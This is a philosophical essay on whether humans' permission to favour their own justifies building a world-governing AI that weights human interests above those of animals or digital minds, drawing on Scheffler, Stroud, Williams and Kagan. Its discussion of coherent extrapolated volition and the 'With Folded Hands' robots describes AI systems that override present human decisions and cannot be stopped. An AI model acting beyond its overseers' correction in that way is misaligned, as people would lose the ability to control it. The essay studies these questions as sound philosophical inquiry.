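# Whether the permission to favour one's own justifies building a governing AI that favours humans

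## The question, and three ways an AI can favour humans

Under most moral theories, people may favour their own. A parent may pay for a child's piano lessons with money that would do more good as famine relief, and few people think worse of her for it. Some philosophers extend this permission to humanity as a whole, so that humans may put other humans ahead of animals, or ahead of any artificial minds that turn out to have feelings. A harder question is whether people may build an AI that favours humans, if that AI would be powerful enough to set the terms on which everyone lives.

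Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue suitable aims, has mostly taken human wishes or human benefit as the target. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, find it "far from obvious" that human preferences are the right target. Tse, Moret and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, object that such proposals largely disregard animals, who are most of the beings that matter morally. Law has barely addressed the issue. As *AI Ethics Guidelines* points out, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not mention animals, though its accompanying voluntary code lists risks to "non-human welfare" among those companies should look for.

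### A choice about meat

In this report, a governing AI is a single AI system that runs the world's economy, has no rival of equal power, and makes decisions that nobody can opt out of. No such system exists.

One of the governing AI's decisions concerns meat. Farms now send more than 70 billion animals to slaughter each year, typically after lives in crowded sheds, according to Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2026) in *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals*. (Farmed fish add over 100 billion more.) The AI could close the sheds and supply everyone with meat grown from cells, which in this example is just as nourishing but tastes a little worse, so people would mildly mind the change. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* predicts that AIs will eventually make this kind of choice without human help, and that superintelligent AI might open up options such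 as cultured meat, brainless animal bodies and animals engineered to enjoy factory farms.

An impartial AI would compare what each side stands to lose, and close the sheds. A human-favouring AI might keep them open, depending on how strongly it favours humans. Suppose, for illustration, that the better meat gives each of eight billion people one unit of welfare a year, and that life in the sheds deprives each of 70 billion animals of two. Humans then gain 8 billion units a year and the animals lose 140 billion. An AI that multiplies human interests by a weight *w* would keep the sheds open only if 8*w* is greater than 140, which means *w* must be above 17.5. An AI that counts human interests double, or even tenfold, would still close the sheds, as an impartial AI would.

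The animals could equally be digital minds. Suppose household software runs slightly more smoothly when the AI builds it out of feeling creatures, which it confines and then deletes by the billion. Whether any software could feel is an open question, but there may be a moral problem even before we know the answer. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that shaping systems with human-level abilities to serve human purposes would plausibly involve deceiving, confining and stunting them, and that a non-negligible chance that they matter morally is enough to make this a serious concern.

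### Partiality and permission

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal qualifies if there is some moral reason to spare it suffering for its own sake, regardless of the effects on others. This definition leaves open how much a moral patient matters, so someone can accept that chickens are moral patients and still rank them well below humans.

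Partiality means giving some beings' interests more weight than impartial reasons alone would support. An impartial agent need not treat everyone alike. It may rescue a human before a rabbit, even if it ranks the two as equals, because the human plausibly loses much more by dying. In the meat example, the units already account for any difference in how deeply people and chickens can enjoy or suffer. The partiality lies in the weight *w*, which is applied to those units.

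It can be hard to tell from a system's choices which of the two explains them. Jotautaitė and colleagues gave language models dilemmas about a sinking boat, in which saving one human meant losing up to 100 dogs or pigs. The models nearly always saved the human, and did so more consistently than either adults or children. Other dilemmas offered a choice between a human and a chimpanzee, and varied how cognitively able each was. When the two were equally able, all eight models declined to prefer either, while human participants still chose the human. At least part of the models' apparent loyalty to humans was therefore probably a preference for cognitive ability. Jotautaitė and colleagues add that longer lifespans and special duties to dependants could also justify saving the human first. The eight models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, which newer models have long since replaced,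 so the result is little guide to what current systems would do.

Speciesism means treating a being's interests as less important because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer, who popularised the word in the 1970s, compares speciesists to racists in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*. He says both let the interests of their own group override the greater interests of those outside it. Critics of human favouritism use the word as an accusation. "Partiality" is the better term when asking whether the favouritism is justified, because it doesn't assume an answer.

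Philosophers also sort reasons by whom they apply to. Suppose you have a reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. If the reason is simply that the call would make *someone* happy, it is agent-neutral, meaning that it applies to everyone. You would have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call equally, and anyone else who could cheer your friend up would have the same reason to do so. The reason is agent-relative if it depends on her being *your* friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the philosopher Philip Pettit's test, under which a reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it in full without referring back to the person who has it.

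An agent-relative permission allows someone to do less than the impartially best thing because of their own life, ties or position. A parent who pays for their child's piano lessons has this kind of permission, and so does someone who spends ten years writing a novel instead of working on malaria.

Pettit's test separates two reasons for favouring humans. The first, "because they are human", does not refer back to whoever is doing the favouring. If it is a good reason, it also applies to a visiting Martian, who should put humans before chickens too. The second, "because they are *our* species", does refer back to those doing the favouring, so the Martian could disregard it. The permission to favour one's own is of this second kind, and an AI has no species of its own to favour.

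A permission to favour one's own is weaker than a duty to do so. Parents seem to have both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* observes that most people would think a parent eccentric, if not monstrous, if she saw her child as merely one among millions. The novelist has only the permission, and would wrong nobody by giving up the book to fight malaria. If humans are merely permitted to favour humans, they may also build an impartial governing AI, perhaps out of generosity, whereas if they have a duty to, building one would betray their own kind. A defence of human-favouring AI that starts from what people may do for their families supports only the permission.

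Whether people may favour their own also depends on what they are doing at the time. The same encyclopedia entry describes a professor with children who sits on a hiring committee. She may put her children before other people's at home, but she must judge the job candidates on merit.

### Control, weight and a say

"An AI that favours humans" can describe three quite different machines.

An AI can favour humans in three ways. In the first, humans keep control of the AI and can correct it, redirect it or switch it off. Many people want this as a safeguard, whatever they think about animals. In the second, the AI gives human interests more weight, as with *w* in the meat example. In the third, only humans' wishes count in setting the AI's goals.

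The best-known proposal for an AI of the third sort is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* by Yudkowsky (2004), an early writer on the risks of superintelligent AI. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his words without helping him, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is to have box B. He proposes that a superintelligence work out the volition of humankind by modelling what people would want if they knew what the AI knows, could think as fast as it does and understood themselves better. The AI would then act where those wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI would prevent that, but it would leave pizza toppings alone because no amount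 of reflection would bring people to agree on them.

In Yudkowsky's sketch, agreement depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and settled wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60%. His sketch also requires less consensus to block an outcome than to bring one about. The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Under CEV, these are the humans now alive. CEV's defenders draw the boundary there partly to keep people from fighting over the AI.

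An AI that consults only humans might not put humans first. Arbital argues that animal-rights activists would not need to seize control of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to protect animals, because most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, and a small minority that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. Yudkowsky also leaves it to humanity's extrapolated wishes whether to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees" later. But Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of people, after as much reflection as anyone could ask for, would still endorse a world in which they had rights and could create artificial people and hurt them. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, stresses that under CEV the interests of animals and digital minds count only as far as humans, on reflection, care about them. His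 alternative would take the interests of all sentient beings into account directly.

Having a say in what the AI does also doesn't give people control over it. Yudkowsky forbids the programmers to adjust a running CEV, since that would be a way of taking over the world. They may switch it off, but only until they set it irrevocably in motion. The rest of humanity can't steer it either, at least at first, because what people would want on reflection can override what they decide today. Yudkowsky still sees the scheme as keeping humankind in charge of its own destiny. That is true in a sense, but people couldn't overrule the AI whenever they wanted to.

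An AI can also give humans extra weight without giving them control or a say. Yudkowsky mentions *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect human life and prevent human pain but care nothing for human liberty. The robots put humans first, but nobody can tell them to stop. Conversely, humans could keep control of an AI that gives them no extra weight. Its makers might set it to benefit all sentient beings, one of the candidate aims Dale and Saad list, while keeping the power to halt it if it malfunctions. But the overseers could use that power to favour humans anyway. If they halt the AI every time it tries to close a chicken shed, the chickens are no better off than they would be under an AI with a very large *w*.

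Of the three features, only weight bears directly on the choice about meat. If humans have control, the outcome depends on what the people in charge order, and if they have a say, it depends on what humans would want after reflection. Weight also most resembles what a parent does for a child, so it is the feature that an argument from personal partiality can most naturally support.

### The transfer argument

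That argument, the transfer argument, runs from what people may do in their own lives to what they may build:

1. People may favour some beings beyond what impartial reasons support.
2. Being human is a ground for such favour.
3. What people may do themselves, they may build an AI to do for them.
4. The permission survives when that AI governs everyone.

Therefore, people may build a governing AI that favours humans.

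The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false. Strict impartialists reject the first premise, but they are a minority, and their view conflicts sharply with common sense. The second premise is harder to justify than it may seem, because the usual examples of permissible favour involve a shared life or a chosen commitment, and a human has neither with most of the other eight billion people.

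The third premise can seem obviously true. If I may buy my daughter a present, surely I may have an AI system order it. A similar premise also seems to underlie a worry that Moret attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The worry is that an AI built to care about animals directly would care about them more than humans do, and that it is hard to explain why humans should build one. This worry has force only if an AI's concern for others ought to match that of its makers.

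The argument needs the fourth premise because the first three, even if all true, justify nothing beyond the present for the daughter. Dale and Saad say there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant to its owner's preferences if it can significantly affect only the owner, but a system that can shape humanity's whole future should not answer to one person's whims. They are comparing one person with all of humanity, while the transfer argument compares humanity with everyone else the AI governs. Their objection to favouring one person may also apply to favouring one species.

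Even if all four premises hold, the argument may justify less than its supporters hope. A permission to favour usually has limits. A father may feed his own child first, but he may not take a stranger's kidney to spare his child a mild illness. If people may count human interests at three times their impartial weight, then by this argument they may build a governing AI that does the same, but that AI would still close the sheds. Keeping them open would require permission to count human interests at more than 17.5 times their impartial weight, far more than most defenders of partiality have in mind when they talk about families. Some protections for animals would survive even a large *w*. Tse, Moret and colleagues ask that AI systems at least prevent harm to animals when doing so requires no significant sacrifice, and slightly worse meat may not be a significant sacrifice.

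If the argument fails, that would not show that a human-favouring AI is wrong, because the case for one need not rest on personal permission. One could defend it as the only arrangement that billions of people with conflicting values would accept without a fight. One could also hold that those who build a governing AI are trustees who hold power for humanity's good. Favouring humanity would then be part of their job, whether or not they felt any attachment to it.

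## What permits a person to favour some over others

The first premise of the transfer argument, that people may favour some beings beyond what impartial reasons support, has few opponents. Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, names the philosopher Shelly Kagan as the most forceful. But the rest of the argument depends on why the premise is true, because a permission applies only where its grounds do. If a mother may favour her son because she has raised him, that reason does not permit anyone to favour a stranger.

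Consequentialism is the main threat to the premise. It holds that each person must always do whatever would have the best outcome overall, judged impartially. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, ranks outcomes by the total satisfaction they contain.

### One person's limited reach

Consequentialists can accept much ordinary favouritism. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick observed that each of us knows our own needs best and has the most chances to meet them, and that most people work hardest when they have something to gain. John Stuart Mill thought that all but one person in a thousand rarely get the chance to be a public benefactor, and otherwise need attend only to the happiness of a few. A stranger's child usually has parents of her own who know her needs and can help her, so children as a whole probably do better when each parent concentrates on their own.

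But none of this gives anyone permission to do less than the best. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, quotes both Mill and Sidgwick and stresses that they are claiming only that looking after your own usually *is* best. When it isn't, their argument doesn't excuse doing it. When Mill published *Utilitarianism* in 1861, a clerk in Leeds could do little about a famine in India, whereas a clerk there today can send money from her phone. For Mill, the one person in a thousand who often has the power to benefit the public must consider everyone whenever she can use it.

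People can now help distant strangers so easily that the demands to help never stop. Someone about to spend £40 on dinner with a friend could do more good by spending it on malaria nets. The same is true of the next £40, and of the evening itself, which they could spend raising more money. Each demand is reasonable on its own, but someone who met them all would soon have no friends. *Permissible Partiality, Projects, and Plural Agency* (Stroud, 2010) draws on Garrett Cullity's argument that even modest duties to help will drive out personal attachments if they apply repeatedly.

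That would be a bleak life, but that doesn't prove that morality can't demand it. As Stroud notes, a great loss to the agent would be a fatal objection if morality were a contract for mutual advantage, which is a contentious assumption. Defenders of the permission need to explain what a person would lose besides her own welfare.

### Projects

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a person who always followed utilitarianism would lose her integrity, by which he meant roughly the connection between what she does and what she believes in. Some commitments, which he called ground projects, are so central to a person that they give her a reason to go on living. A ground project might be a novel, a marriage or a political cause. A utilitarian has to regard it as "one satisfaction among others, and a dispensable one". She must drop it as soon as doing so would produce more satisfaction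 overall, even if that is only because of what somebody else decided to do.

Taken at face value, the objection that consequentialism can require people to set their projects aside applies to almost every moral view when things get bad enough. A novelist must stop typing to pull a child out of a pond, for example. Scheffler suggests that consequentialism cuts people off from their own convictions by requiring them to give each project exactly as much time as its impartial value warrants. People come to care about things without first working out how much good their caring will do, and they often care out of all proportion to it.

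Stroud argues that only agents are subject to moral demands, and that agents necessarily have projects. To have a project is to put more energy into it than into other things that may be just as worthwhile, so a morality that forbade this would require agents to stop being agents. If the argument works, morality must leave people some room for their projects, though not necessarily much.

Moral views also do not have to accommodate every project. Scheffler imagines, for example, a sadist who earns his living by torturing political prisoners and whose actions fit his values perfectly.

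Appealing to a person's projects also can't easily explain why favouring someone is sometimes a duty, as Lange notes. Parents aren't free to abandon their children in the way the novelist is free to abandon her book.

### Scheffler's prerogative

Scheffler calls the permission he defends an agent-centred prerogative. He first rejects a version in which people owe the world half their time and may do anything they like with the other half. That would split each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and the egoist could spend his half doing terrible things. Scheffler's own version applies to every choice. An agent may give her own interests *M* times as much weight as anyone else's. Let *S* be what she would sacrifice by doing the best act, and let *L* be what others would lose if she declined. She may decline if

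*L* ≤ *M* × *S*

Suppose *M* is 10, and a Saturday spent helping at a food bank would cost you 5 units of welfare. You may stay in bed as long as others lose no more than 50 units as a result. So you may stay in bed if your help would be worth 40 units to them, even though they would gain eight times what you would lose, but you must go if it would be worth 60.

You also have to compare staying in bed with every better option, not just the best one. Suppose you could instead send the food bank some money, which would leave you 1 unit worse off and be worth 30 to others. You may then no longer stay in bed and do nothing, because 30 is more than ten times 1. But you still needn't go in person (assuming again that your help is worth 40), because going would leave you 4 units worse off than sending money and bring others only 10 more, which is less than ten times 4.

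The prerogative never forbids the best act. Someone who wants to give up all her Saturdays may do so, and so may someone whose project is to do as much good as possible. But the prerogative gives no extra permission to an agent who would give up nothing by doing the best act, because a loss of zero multiplied by ten is still zero.

Scheffler also suggests that people who make promises or voluntarily take on special obligations ordinarily lose the permission to give their own interests extra weight against the interests of those they are obligated to.

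Scheffler doesn't give *M* a value, and he calls the appearance of mathematical precision artificial. He also leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that nobody ever has to make them. Lange's examples use small ratios. You might keep one unit of happiness for yourself instead of giving a stranger five, which requires an *M* of 5, or give two units to an old friend instead of five to the stranger, which requires an *M* of 2.5.

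### Withholding help and doing harm

Whether an agent may decline depends only on the sizes of *L* and *S*, not on how the loss comes about. Kagan objected that this can permit killing for money. Most people think they needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Suppose $10,000 is worth 5 units to you and a life is worth 5,000 to the person living it. With *M* at 10 you would have to pay, so to match common opinion *M* must be at least 1,000. Now suppose you stand to inherit $10,000 from your uncle. You forgo 5 units if you leave him alone, and he loses 5,000 if you kill him, so with *M* at 1,000 you may kill him. With a smaller *M* you may not kill him, but you would have to pay to save the stranger.

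Scheffler replied in an essay added to the revised edition of his book. His least controversial point is that avoiding harm to others usually requires little sacrifice. Preventing deaths from famine in distant countries could use up much of your income, whereas not sending poisoned food there requires almost no sacrifice. Because the sacrifice, *S*, is so small, the prerogative does very little to justify sending the food.

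Kagan's example seems to avoid this reply, because $10,000 is at stake in both cases. But Scheffler denies that the two costs are equal. People mind losing money they already have more than they mind missing out on money they never had. The inheritance would also bring fear, shame, the risk of prison and perhaps a ruined character, so most people would be better off without it. In that case *S* is zero or less, and no value of *M* makes the killing permissible.

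That answer works for most nephews, but one without a conscience would feel no shame, so the prerogative would seem to reward his callousness. Scheffler replies that not all the penalties are psychological, and that a lack of qualms doesn't show that killing is really in the man's interest. He adds that if people routinely killed for profit, life would resemble a war of all against all, whereas people keeping their savings has no such effect. But as he admits, no single murder has those consequences, and the prerogative applies to single acts. So whether it permits the killing still depends partly on the details of the nephew's life, and most people would want the uncle's safety to have a firmer basis.

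One could instead write a ban on harming into the prerogative itself. Under this "no-harm" version, people may give their own interests extra weight, but they may not harm anyone unless doing so would produce the best outcome available. Scheffler suggests a practical reason for the ban, which he thinks has considerable force. People can learn and obey bans on harming more easily than demands to help, and such bans fit our natural sense of what each person is responsible for. He prefers this reason to the idea that harming is simply worse than failing to help, which would presumably make it wrong to kill one person even to prevent five murders. He finds it hard to see why morality should forbid an act that leads to fewer murders. He claims only that the prerogative *can* take the no-harm form, and accepts that some readers will still want a better reason why it should.

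Common sense includes some limit of this kind, whatever explains it, and the limit matters for the choice about meat. Keeping the sheds open required a weight above 17.5. That is much higher than Lange's 5, but low compared with the weight people seem to give their own interests when they decline to save strangers. So the number alone may not defeat the transfer argument. The bigger difficulty is that people breed, confine and kill the chickens, whereas they only fail to rescue the strangers. If the ban on harming covers chickens, it forbids this treatment for the sake of a slightly better dinner, however large *M* is. Someone who replies that the ban protects only humans would need a separate argument, because a permission to give your own interests extra weight doesn't determine whom you may harm.

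### Whom the permission covers

Scheffler's formula multiplies the agent's *own* interests. He clearly means to leave room for personal relationships, but read strictly, the formula allows only favouritism towards oneself. It would cover the novelist but not the mother who pays for piano lessons, since her child is the one who gains. Stroud looks for a version that also covers favouring other people.

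The permission to favour some people over others might depend on a list of approved relations, such as child, sibling and friend. Stroud finds it odd that such a list could settle whom people may favour regardless of how they feel. If you care nothing for your sister, a permission to put her ahead of needier people is pointless, and it leaves those people worse off. The permission might instead cover whatever a person cares about. But this might let Jerry, a fanatical fan of the Red Sox baseball team, benefit the team ahead of people in urgent need merely because he badly wants it to win.

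Stroud bases the permission on projects, which differ from wishes because people put time and energy into them. Two people may want the Democrats to win an election, but only the one who spends her evenings mobilising voters has made it her project. This covers friends and family because people pursue many of their projects with them. Stroud and her daughter practise the piano together every evening, and Stroud thinks this deserves more attention than her paying for the lessons.

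The permission is narrow on this account. Suppose you play in a quintet, and the cellist needs a new bow that she can't afford. You may buy it with money that would otherwise have gone to famine relief, because the quintet can't carry on without it. But if she needs the money for dental work unrelated to her playing, you may not help her ahead of the famine victims just because you play together. As Stroud puts it, you may favour "the project but not the person". She also thinks her account gives no special permission to someone who likes to put his own ethnic group first, because he and the group aren't acting together. The same could be said of someone who puts his own species first.

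Most people would think that you may help a friend with her dental bill. Stroud accepts that her account departs from common opinion here, and she mentions other cases that it handles badly. Old friends who have lived thousands of miles apart for years may no longer do much together. A newborn arguably isn't an agent, so her father can't have a joint project with her. He does put a great deal of time and energy into raising her, and one could call that an individual project. Stroud isn't sure that this satisfactorily explains why he may put her first, and she seems right to hesitate, because his daughter matters to him in a way that a project like a half-finished novel does not.

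### Relationships, and the people in them

Perhaps a person's relationships permit her to favour some people over others. In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, Scheffler (2004) argues that if you value a relationship for its own sake, you see it as giving you reasons to act. Someone who saw no more reason to visit her friend in hospital than to visit the patient in the next bed would hardly be valuing the friendship. He thinks that valuing a project also gives people reasons, but that they may ignore these, whereas it is wrong to ignore the reasons that come from relationships. This would explain why parents have duties that novelists lack. Niko Kolodny also grounds partiality in relationships, which he thinks have final value, meaning that they are valuable as ends.

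In *Solving the Puzzle of Partiality*, Um doubts that a relationship has value of its own. It would be absurd, for instance, to call the tie between a parent and child valuable regardless of what it does for either of them. Um also sees something wrong with acting for the sake of a relationship. In a case Um takes from the philosopher Michael Stocker, a friend visits you in hospital. You would hope she came because you are her friend, and you would be hurt to learn that she came to promote the general happiness. But you might also be a little hurt if she had come for the sake of the relationship.

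Keller (2013), in *Partiality*, concludes that the reason to favour someone lies in that individual. He adapts a case from Williams in which a man can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning, and would be having one thought too many if he stopped to consult a moral principle. In Keller's version, you are on the lower level of a pier with a life preserver, and someone on the upper level calls down what she can see. She tells you first that someone is drowning, then that it is someone you care about, then that it is a good friend of yours, and finally that it is Donald. Keller thinks your motive is complete only once you know it is Donald, because you act for his sake.

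A stranger's life is worth as much as your friend Donald's. To explain why you may still put Donald first, Keller distinguishes facts that give people reasons from facts that merely enable other facts to do so. Suppose you have promised to drive someone to the airport. The promise gives you a reason to go. Your having made it freely isn't a further reason, but the promise wouldn't bind you if someone had forced you to make it. According to Keller, friendship is also an enabling fact. Your reason to help Donald is that it would be good for him, and your friendship makes that a reason for you to give him special treatment.

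Um is unconvinced. Only one person is drowning in Keller's example, so knowing that someone is drowning would already be reason enough to throw the life preserver. The example would need a second person in the water to show why you may prefer Donald. If someone asks why you fixed this woman's car and not a stranger's, the natural answer is that she is your friend. Her worth as a person can't be the answer, because the stranger has the same worth. Löschke (2014), in *Partiality, Agent-Relative Reasons, and the Individuals View*, also thinks that Keller gives a misleading account of agent-relative reasons. Defenders of the relationships view have a reply, which Lange traces to Kolodny, to the worry about motives. Your friendship can be the reason you visit the hospital while your attention stays on your friend.

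The relationships view looks stronger on this point, but the choice between it and Keller's view makes little difference to the transfer argument. Even on Keller's view, you need a relationship with Donald before his welfare can give you a reason to favour him. Someone who has never met Donald but sees his full worth as a person still has no special reason to save him before anyone else.

Favouring friends also disadvantages people who have none. Lange describes a society of three people, A, B and C. When A and B become close, they gain the pleasures of the relationship and a stronger claim on each other's help, while C gains neither. A defender can rightly say that A still owes C everything she owed before and merely owes B more, but if A has time to help only B or C, C goes without help.

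### What reciprocity adds

Um's own proposal is that the value lies in what people do within a relationship, such as talking, giving presents and looking after each other. Suppose a boy called Jayden gets a toy gorilla for Christmas from his father, who has thought hard about what Jayden would like. A girl called Alice gets the same toy from an anonymous donor. She wants it just as much, but only Jayden's toy is also an expression of his father's love.

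Um argues that mutual love also helps to justify putting a loved one before strangers. A husband enjoys making his wife happy, and she wants him to enjoy it. She would be disappointed to discover that he got nothing out of it, so part of what makes her happy is that he benefits too. A stranger would have no such interest in his happiness. Most fellow citizens have no such interest in one another either, and Um leaves open whether the account could cover them.

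A newborn can't return her father's concern in this way, because she presumably has no idea that anything is good or bad for him. Most people would still say that he has a duty to put her first. If he needed reciprocity to favour her, he would have less right to put her first than he has with his wife. Um can accept that he doesn't need it, because a good parent cares for a child for the child's own sake, whether or not the child cares back. A shared history of a few hours can't explain much either. Her dependence on him seems to matter more. Lange describes a view on which special duties arise when we make people particularly vulnerable to what we do, and few people are as vulnerable to anyone as a baby is to her parents.

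Stroud's account does little to justify a woman's favouring her father once he has advanced dementia and no longer recognises her, because they have no joint projects left. He used to want her to be happy, but he may no longer be able to want that for anyone. They do still share fifty years of history. Um discusses a similar case, in which a sick old woman gets identical treatment from her own child and from a professional carer. In Um's view, the child's care is special because of their history and the attitude with which the child gives it. Neither depends on whether the mother can still respond. The daughter may likewise put her father first.

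Reciprocity can therefore strengthen the case for favouring someone, but it is also permissible to favour people who can't reciprocate. Favouring someone is much harder to justify without something on the agent's side, such as the responsibility the father has taken on for his baby or the daughter's memory of the man who brought her up. The table shows what an agent needs to rely on each ground.

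| Ground | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Limited reach | Little power to help distant strangers, and other people who will help them |
| Ground projects (Williams) | Commitments at the centre of her own life |
| Agent-centred prerogative (Scheffler) | A sacrifice of her own, equal to at least 1/*M* of what others would lose |
| Joint projects (Stroud) | Something that she and the person she favours are doing together |
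| Relationships (Kolodny) | A relationship with that person that is valuable as an end |
| Individuals (Keller) | A relationship with that person, which lets his or her good give her special reasons |
| Reciprocity (Um) | Someone who cares about her in return, and wants her to gain from helping |

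## Whether being human is a ground for favour

Most humans will never meet each other, so the friendships, joint projects and mutual care that let people favour their own can't explain why they may favour humans in general. The second premise of the transfer argument, that being human is a ground for favour, therefore needs other support. Bernard Williams offered some in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death in 2003. Peter Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu both replied to the essay, though Savulescu also called it the most sophisticated defence of its view. Grau (2016) defends Williams against both replies in *A Sensible Speciesism?*.

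### No cosmic point of view

Williams argues that there is no test of cosmic importance for humans to pass or fail, because there is no cosmic point of view. In the Renaissance, he says, nearly everyone believed that humans had a definite importance in the scheme of things. Some thought humans were the most perfect beings in creation. Martin Luther thought they were wretched and fallen, but he assumed that God cared a great deal about their condition. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell held a gloomy modern version of the same belief when he wrote about the tininess of the earth and the pitiless expanse of the universe. On this reading, Russell accepted the test and thought humans failed it.

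Human life can be important from a human point of view. Williams uses this to answer critics who think that anyone who puts humans first must believe that humans matter more in absolute terms. A person may put humans first simply because humans matter more *to us*, which is an agent-relative reason.

Savulescu objects that impartialists don't need a cosmic point of view either. They can say that pain is bad, and that its badness gives everyone a reason to relieve it, whether or not they care. Williams rejected such reasons. He thought that a person has a reason to do something only if she could arrive at it by deliberating soundly from what already motivates her. Savulescu finds this alarming, since it seems to mean that parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to start. Grau replies that deliberation can change what people care about, and that Williams lets it start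 from their loyalties, projects and emotional responses as well as their desires. Grau also points out that if some reasons don't depend on what anyone cares about, they could include reasons for humans to care about humanity.

They could, but someone would have to show that they do. If there is no cosmic point of view, humans can't be absolutely more important than chickens. So far, Williams has removed an objection to favouring humans without giving a reason to favour them.

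### "It's a human being"

Critics such as Singer say that "she's human" is no better a reason to favour someone than "she's white". Williams answers that few racists thought a man's race was by itself a reason to deny him a job. Some discriminated without giving any reason, and when pressed for one, they claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. These claims were false, and they helped to sustain the discrimination. People who put humans first seldom offer a similar justification. If they hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send all the help they can without asking anything more about the people inside.

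Humans have languages, literatures and technologies that no other animal has. Williams doubts that this explains why people eat pigs and not each other. Anyone who thinks it does must believe that it is simply better for culture to flourish than for whatever pigs do to flourish, and that claim relies again on the cosmic point of view. Singer bases the special wrongness of killing most humans on capacities such as self-awareness and rationality, which make someone a *person* in the philosophical sense and which he assesses in each individual. Williams asks why those capacities should count when being human doesn't. If they count because people value them, then being human should count for the same reason, since people value that too.

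Savulescu objects that racists could also treat race as a basic reason and stop making claims about intelligence. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a racist who gave up the lies and just said "he's white" would still be a racist. Williams concedes that the difference in structure doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice.

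The burning building may not be a good example either. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, ask how many resources people would send if the humans inside were permanently unconscious, and expect that people would feel far less urgency. They also imagine a permanently unconscious human in one room and a benevolent alien, with all the capacities of a person, in another. If you have time to save only one, they think you must save the alien. In Williams's version everyone would assume that the people inside were ordinary men, women and children, so the example can't separate concern for humans from concern for persons.

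Grau thinks everyday practice separates being human from having certain capacities. He borrows an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond: we don't eat our dead. A corpse has no capacities, so it is hard to explain the taboo without mentioning that the corpse was a human being. The taboo is good evidence that being human matters to people in some way, but weaker evidence that a living human's interests outweigh someone else's, because burying a body doesn't put anyone's food or life at stake.

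The meaning of "human" is also disputed. Savulescu argues that species boundaries are arbitrary, because they depend on genes or on who can breed with whom. He imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that the everyday idea of a human being is much older than genetics and has never depended on it. The silicon people would count as human in this everyday sense, which is the one that matters to Williams. This is a good answer to Savulescu, but it leaves the boundary vague. Anyone building a human-favouring AI would have to decide, for instance, whether a digital copy of a dead woman's mind counts as human.

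### Kagan's doubts about the charge of prejudice

Shelly Kagan, the leading opponent of personal partiality, partly sides with those who put humans first. In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) says he long found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling but now doubts it. Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, sets out the argument behind the charge: equal interests matter equally, and two interests are equal if they make the same difference to their owners' welfare. Speciesists think that a human's pain matters more than an octopus's equal pain, so speciesism is false.

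Kagan objects that the first step has exceptions. Many people think a murderer's deserved suffering matters less than an innocent person's equal suffering. Singer could allow for this by saying that equal interests matter equally unless their owners differ in a morally relevant way. But a speciesist will then say that species *is* a morally relevant difference, and Singer would need a further argument against that. GREEA's *New paper of F. Jaquet, « What's Wrong with Speciesism »* describes a dilemma of this sort, in which the principle either has counterexamples or assumes what Singer set out to prove.

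Kagan adds that Singer also draws a line, since he counts only the interests of sentient beings, and Kagan thinks that "speciesism is no more a mere prejudice than sentientism". Lee replies convincingly that an octopus clearly has interests, which a speciesist discounts, but it isn't clear that anything without consciousness has interests at all. Someone who ignores a table may therefore not be discounting any interests.

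Kagan also thinks that most people aren't really speciesists. He attributes to them a view he calls modal personism, on which a being counts for more if it is a person or could have been one. This includes a human baby born with severe brain damage, who could have developed normally. Kagan isn't confident that the view can be defended. Singer replies in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) that natural-law ethicists have long held a similar view, that individuals count for more if typical adults of their species are persons.

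*Our Fellow Creatures*, by the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2005), challenges the idea that individuals should be judged by their kind. In his example, every human is born with original sin and deserves hell, except for one woman whom God inexplicably made without it. If her kind determined how God should treat her, she would deserve hell too, but most people would expect a just God to judge her as an individual.

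If modal personism is true, it benefits humans but doesn't support the second premise. A Martian would have the same reason as anyone else to put persons first, so an AI that did so would be impartial. It would rank people above chickens according to how much personhood matters, but it would also have to rank visiting aliens, and any digital minds that were persons, alongside people.

### The observer who takes on all suffering

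Singer's deepest concern is with suffering, a concern that utilitarians often explain by imagining an ideal observer. Roderick Firth, an American philosopher, described this figure in 1952 as "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal". In the version that Williams discusses, the observer is aware of all the suffering in the world, takes all of it on equally, and wants there to be as little as possible. Utilitarians use the observer to correct for the way most people's sympathy fades from family to strangers to other species.

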